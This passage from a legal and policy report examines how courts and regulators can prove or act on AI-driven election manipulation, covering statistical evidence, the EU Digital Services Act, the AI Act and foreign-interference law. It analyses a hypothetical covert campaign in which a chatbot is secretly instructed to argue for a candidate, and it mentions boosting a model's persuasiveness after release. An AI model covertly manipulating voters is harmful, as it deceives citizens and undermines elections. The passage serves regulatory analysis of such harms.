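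The judge found that the method relied on "an assumption that determines the outcome" (Bridges, 2005, *Court's Oral Decision*). Four of the felons, all from precincts that Gregoire had won, testified that they had voted for Rossi, but the experts' method would have deducted part of those four votes from Gregoire's total. The data were also one-sided, with too many illegal votes from places where Gregoire had done well. Her party found 647 more felons who had voted, mostly in precincts that Rossi had won. The judge let the result stand and deducted the four votes from Rossi's total.

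The model of the AI campaign has the same weakness. An expert who applies a 3% effect from a survey experiment to 800,000 voters assumes that those voters are like the people in the survey. At the original margin, that assumption alone can raise a 31% probability to 69%.

A very precise figure can hide a bad assumption. In December 2020, Texas told the US Supreme Court that Joe Biden's chance of winning four states, given Donald Trump's lead at 3 a.m., was less than one in a quadrillion. *A Misuse of Statistical Reasoning* (2022) explains that the calculation treated the votes counted before and after 3 a.m. as random samples of the same electorate. But many of the later votes were postal ballots, which more Democrats than Republicans had requested. Texas's expert also thought it suspicious that Biden had done better in those states than Hillary Clinton had in 2016, but a comparison with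 the other states would have shown that Biden's share was higher than Clinton's in all 50.

Another mistake is to confuse the probability of the evidence with the probability of the explanation. In a disputed Pennsylvania election, the economist Orley Ashenfelter compared the absentee votes with the votes cast on machines. Dartmouth's *Class 14*, a set of teaching notes, quotes a newspaper as reporting a 6% probability that random variation had caused the unusual result. More likely, 6% was how often random variation alone would produce a result that unusual. The probability of fraud also depends on how common fraud is, so the 6% figure doesn't make it 94%.

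A lawyer could make the same mistake with the AI campaign by telling the court that the finding is statistically significant and leaving the judge to infer that the campaign decided the election. The estimate of 2% is two standard errors above zero, so a campaign with no effect would produce an estimate that high only about 2% of the time. This is strong evidence that the campaign moved some votes, but the probability that it moved enough to decide the election is still 31%.

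### Which safeguards help

The simplest protection is to fix the method before anyone knows the result. Chen and colleagues registered the analysis for both of their experiments in advance. An election dispute may have to be decided within days, so an electoral commission could publish a method before the campaign begins. It would specify what counts as reaching a voter, which experiments to use and how to allow for effects that fade. The allowance for fading can by itself change the ruling, because the effect in Chen and colleagues' first experiment fell from 13 points on the day to 5 points five weeks later.

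Experts should also report probabilities for a range of assumptions instead of a single figure. If the effect is anywhere from 1% to 3% and the other inputs stay the same, the probability that the campaign was decisive in the invented election runs from about 7% to 69%. That range would show a judge that the evidence can't settle the question. The Venice Commission wants judges to be just as open about their own method and reasoning when the effect of a breach on the number of votes is hard to quantify.

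Opposing experts helped in Washington, where they challenged both the assumption and the choice of data. Experts can do this only if both sides have the same records, so a chatbot company shouldn't be able to give its exposure logs to one side alone. But if each side hires an expert whose estimate favours it, the judge may be no better informed. A court-appointed expert could at least identify which inputs the other experts disagree about.

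Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether such models belong in court. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* argued that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials, and that these methods conflicted with other important values. Hickey's *Accuracy Counts* (2008) calls for courts to use statistics more when illegal votes exceed the winning margin. Letting the result stand may deny office to the real winner, while a new election lets a changed electorate decide. But Hickey's preferred remedy is a form of proportionate deduction, the approach that Bridges had rejected. He also accepts that adjusting the totals can look as if judges rather than voters chose the winner.

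For AI persuasion, the model is more useful for ruling out a changed result than for proving one. With a margin of 80,000 votes, the campaign had about a 0.1% chance of being decisive, and raising its effect from 2% to 3% increases that chance to only about 2%. With a margin of 40,000 votes, the same change in effect reverses the conclusion about whether the campaign was decisive.

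## When can regulators act without proving a changed outcome?

Many rules on AI and online platforms let regulators act once a company has hidden something it had to disclose, failed to check for a danger, or released a product that is likely to manipulate people. Regulators usually don't have to work out who would have won an election otherwise. In the invented election, the 31% chance that the covert campaign decided the result is too low for a but-for test, but these rules don't require that test.

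The easiest breaches to prove involve conduct alone. Under the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, a political advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor. A regulator who finds one without a label has proved a breach, even if nobody saw the advertisement. Breaches of rules about risk and likely effect take more evidence to prove, and it is less clear how much.

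### A duty to look for risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, taking into account how severe and probable each one is. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), those risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Companies must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The guidelines recommend having these measures in place at least one to six months before an electoral period and keeping them for at least a month after the election.

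Because of the word "foreseeable", a platform can breach this duty before anybody votes. In a case like Romania's, a regulator would have to show that coordinated posting could foreseeably push a candidate into people's feeds, and that the platform had not properly examined or countered that risk. It would not have to show that the candidate gained any votes. The Commission's proceedings against TikTok over that election were still open in October 2026, so nobody knows yet how much evidence the test requires when the risk is to an election.

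The Act's wording gives little help. *Making systemic risk assessments work* says it only "vaguely defines" the risks and the measures. Liberties and EPD, two European civil liberties and democracy groups, complain that the companies' reports are often superficial about elections and contain very little on how recommendation algorithms shape political debate.

### What the Commission relied on against TikTok

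The best guide to the evidence is two sets of preliminary findings about TikTok's design, although they concern mental health rather than elections. In February 2026, the European Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). In November, it objected to the way the main feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user engages with, including videos about sadness or body image.

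*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos to find out what the feed shows people. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission relied on published research and on experts such as psychologists and psychiatrists for the link between design and harm. It used TikTok's risk reports and internal documents to argue that the company had not assessed the danger properly. In February, for example, it pointed out that TikTok had disregarded how long minors used the app at night.

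The published findings combine evidence of general causation with evidence of exposure, without identifying anyone who became ill because of TikTok. The rest of the case is about what the company failed to do.

Isola (2026) describes one such failure in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok has a tool that breaks up runs of similar videos. The company rated the remaining risk as "Medium", partly based on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the tool works on videos that don't break those rules, so counting removals can't show whether users still get runs of similar videos.

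Platforms may hold much better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without protections against repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with other users would show what the protections did. A regulator could ask for a similar comparison if a platform had tested protections against coordinated political posting.

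TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*). The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, but the public can't check all of it because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That secrecy would be harder to defend in a case about an election, where voters also need a reason to trust the finding.

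An election case could use the same mix of evidence, but the research would be its weakest part because its findings differ. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm changed political views, while Meta's experiments found no measurable effect on attitudes.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially ..." people's behaviour. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and this must cause, or be "reasonably likely to cause", someone significant harm.

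The words about a decision sound like a but-for test for each person. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets them more loosely, requiring a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The effects don't need to have fully materialised if scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life impact indicate that they are likely. Persuasion experiments are therefore much more useful to a regulator applying this ban than to an election court. The guidelines don't bind courts, though, which could still insist on the stricter reading.

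Secretly instructing a popular chatbot to argue for candidate A would probably count as manipulation, because the guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims. The significant harm is harder to identify. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and mention broader societal harm only as something that may accompany them. A voter who chooses A because of a chatbot doesn't obviously suffer any of the four main types. But the guidelines name elections among the sensitive contexts "where serious harmful consequences are likely to occur", so a regulator could argue that the harm requirement is met.

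The ban fits the vaccination example better, because a child who catches measles suffers physical harm, and the law covers harm to people other than the person manipulated.

### Systems built to influence votes

The AI Act permits AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote, but classes them as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and keep automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs would be useful to an election court because the number of people reached was one of the main uncertainties in the invented election. Tools that only help a campaign with logistics are exempt.

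Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a regulator can read in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot sold to win votes would be easy to classify. If someone secretly added political instructions to an ordinary chatbot, those documents wouldn't mention them, so investigators would have to find the instructions first.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an online copy of the rules, defines these as incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. The list doesn't include a distorted election, and the closest item is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance limits this item to significant interference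 on a large scale.

The causal link is easier to establish than the harm. The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The draft guidance accepts indirect links, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. If an AI system misreads a medical test and a doctor then makes a harmful decision, the provider has to report the incident. By the same reasoning, a provider shouldn't be excused from reporting just because voters make up their own minds.

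An amendment in July 2026 delayed some of these rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems that influence votes | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |

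The duty to report incidents covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should start to matter for vote-influencing systems in December 2027 too.

General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, have separate rules. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories to the 2025 code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

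Under the code, the evidence is about what a model could do, so a company can test how persuasive the model is before any campaign exists. But the test may underestimate the danger, because a campaigner could make the model more persuasive after release, for instance by having a second model pick the best of several draft replies.

### Intent and the average person

Outside AI law, some offences depend on what a person was trying to do. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, a person commits a crime if they use improper means, such as misrepresentation, on behalf of a foreign power and intend to interfere in how people vote or make other political decisions. It is also a crime if they are reckless about whether their conduct will have that effect.

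Prosecutors don't have to show that anybody's vote changed. In an AI campaign, the hidden instructions could be unusually good evidence of intent, because the operator has written down what the AI was meant to achieve. But prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including the link to a foreign power, which is still disputed in Romania. The offence also doesn't cover a purely domestic campaign, however deceptive.

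Intent matters less in consumer law. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority needn't prove that a company's conduct changed anybody's purchases, only that it is "likely" to affect the decision of an average consumer, someone "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Officials and judges use their own judgement about how a typical person would react, with help from behavioural research, rather than a statistical test. Even accurate information can be misleading if the company presents it in a way that distorts it.

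The directive doesn't apply to votes, but the European Commission borrows its approach for the AI Act's ban. The test is whether a technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the targeted group. This fits elections poorly, because the covert campaign for A could have decided the result by switching 2.5% of the people it reached, while the typical recipient voted as planned. For highly personalised manipulation, the Commission's guidelines let authorities consider particular individuals instead, which suits chatbots better.

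### What these rules give up

The main advantage of these rules is that a regulator can demand changes while they can still protect voters. It doesn't need an estimate of how many votes changed, which may never exist. The rules also give companies less reason to hide evidence of a campaign's effect, since they can be liable without that evidence.

But a loose test can lead regulators to restrict lawful speech. In the November case, investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition. Few people would mind if teenagers saw fewer videos about extreme dieting, but the same reasoning could cover lawful political videos that praise one candidate and repeatedly appear in the feeds of people who like him. Nearly any popular service could foreseeably affect an election, so requiring a foreseeable effect rules out very little.

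A platform may also show less political content for fear of a large fine. Under the Commission's election guidelines, platforms should consider freedom of expression, but Liberties and EPD say that, in their reports, the companies largely overlook the danger of removing too much. Regulators could reduce this risk by concentrating on fake accounts and hidden payments rather than what people say, and by asking for evidence that a measure works before requiring it.

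These rules also can't settle whether a result should stand. If the Commission fined TikTok over Romania's election, politicians might present the fine as proof that the election was stolen, although it would only establish that the company had managed a risk badly. A platform could also follow every rule and still carry a campaign that changed who won.

### Should the remedy set the standard?

It seems sensible to ask for less proof before an audit than before a fine, and less before a fine than before an annulment. Decision theory gives a simple version of this idea. Let *C* be the harm done by acting when there was no need, *M* the harm done by failing to act when there was, and *p* the probability that action is needed. Acting does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pM*, which means when

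*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

The ratios in this table are invented, and people will disagree about them.

| Step | What has to be true | *C* compared with *M* | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a platform to keep its records | Someone broke a rule | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Audit the platform | The platform broke a rule | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Fine the platform | The platform broke a rule | 3 to 1 | 75% |
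| Annul the election | A breach changed who won | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A fine requires more certainty here than annulment does (75% rather than 50%), but it is usually easier to justify. A few documents can show that a company skipped a risk assessment, whereas deciding whether a breach changed the winner requires an estimate of votes. The remedy should therefore determine both what must be proved and how sure the decision-maker must be. Foreign interference offences require a very high standard of proof but no evidence of an effect on votes.

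By the same formula, a lenient election court that annuls a result when there is a 31% chance that the campaign changed the winner must believe that leaving the wrong person in office is more than about 2.2 times as bad as cancelling a valid election. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, it should let the result stand.

European law already follows some of this logic. A provider must report an incident if there is a reasonable likelihood that its AI system caused it, and Taylor Wessing notes that the first report can be incomplete. The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the AI Act's prohibitions narrowly, partly because breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about election risks on 5 December 2024, the day before Romania's court annulled the election and before the Commission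 could have proved a breach.

A public warning like those Canada's panel can issue, however, may itself lose a party votes, so it should require more evidence than less harmful measures do. Ordering a platform to restrict a candidate's videos in the last week of a campaign may also lose votes. Even if the order is temporary, the candidate can't get that week back, so it should require much stronger evidence than an audit does.
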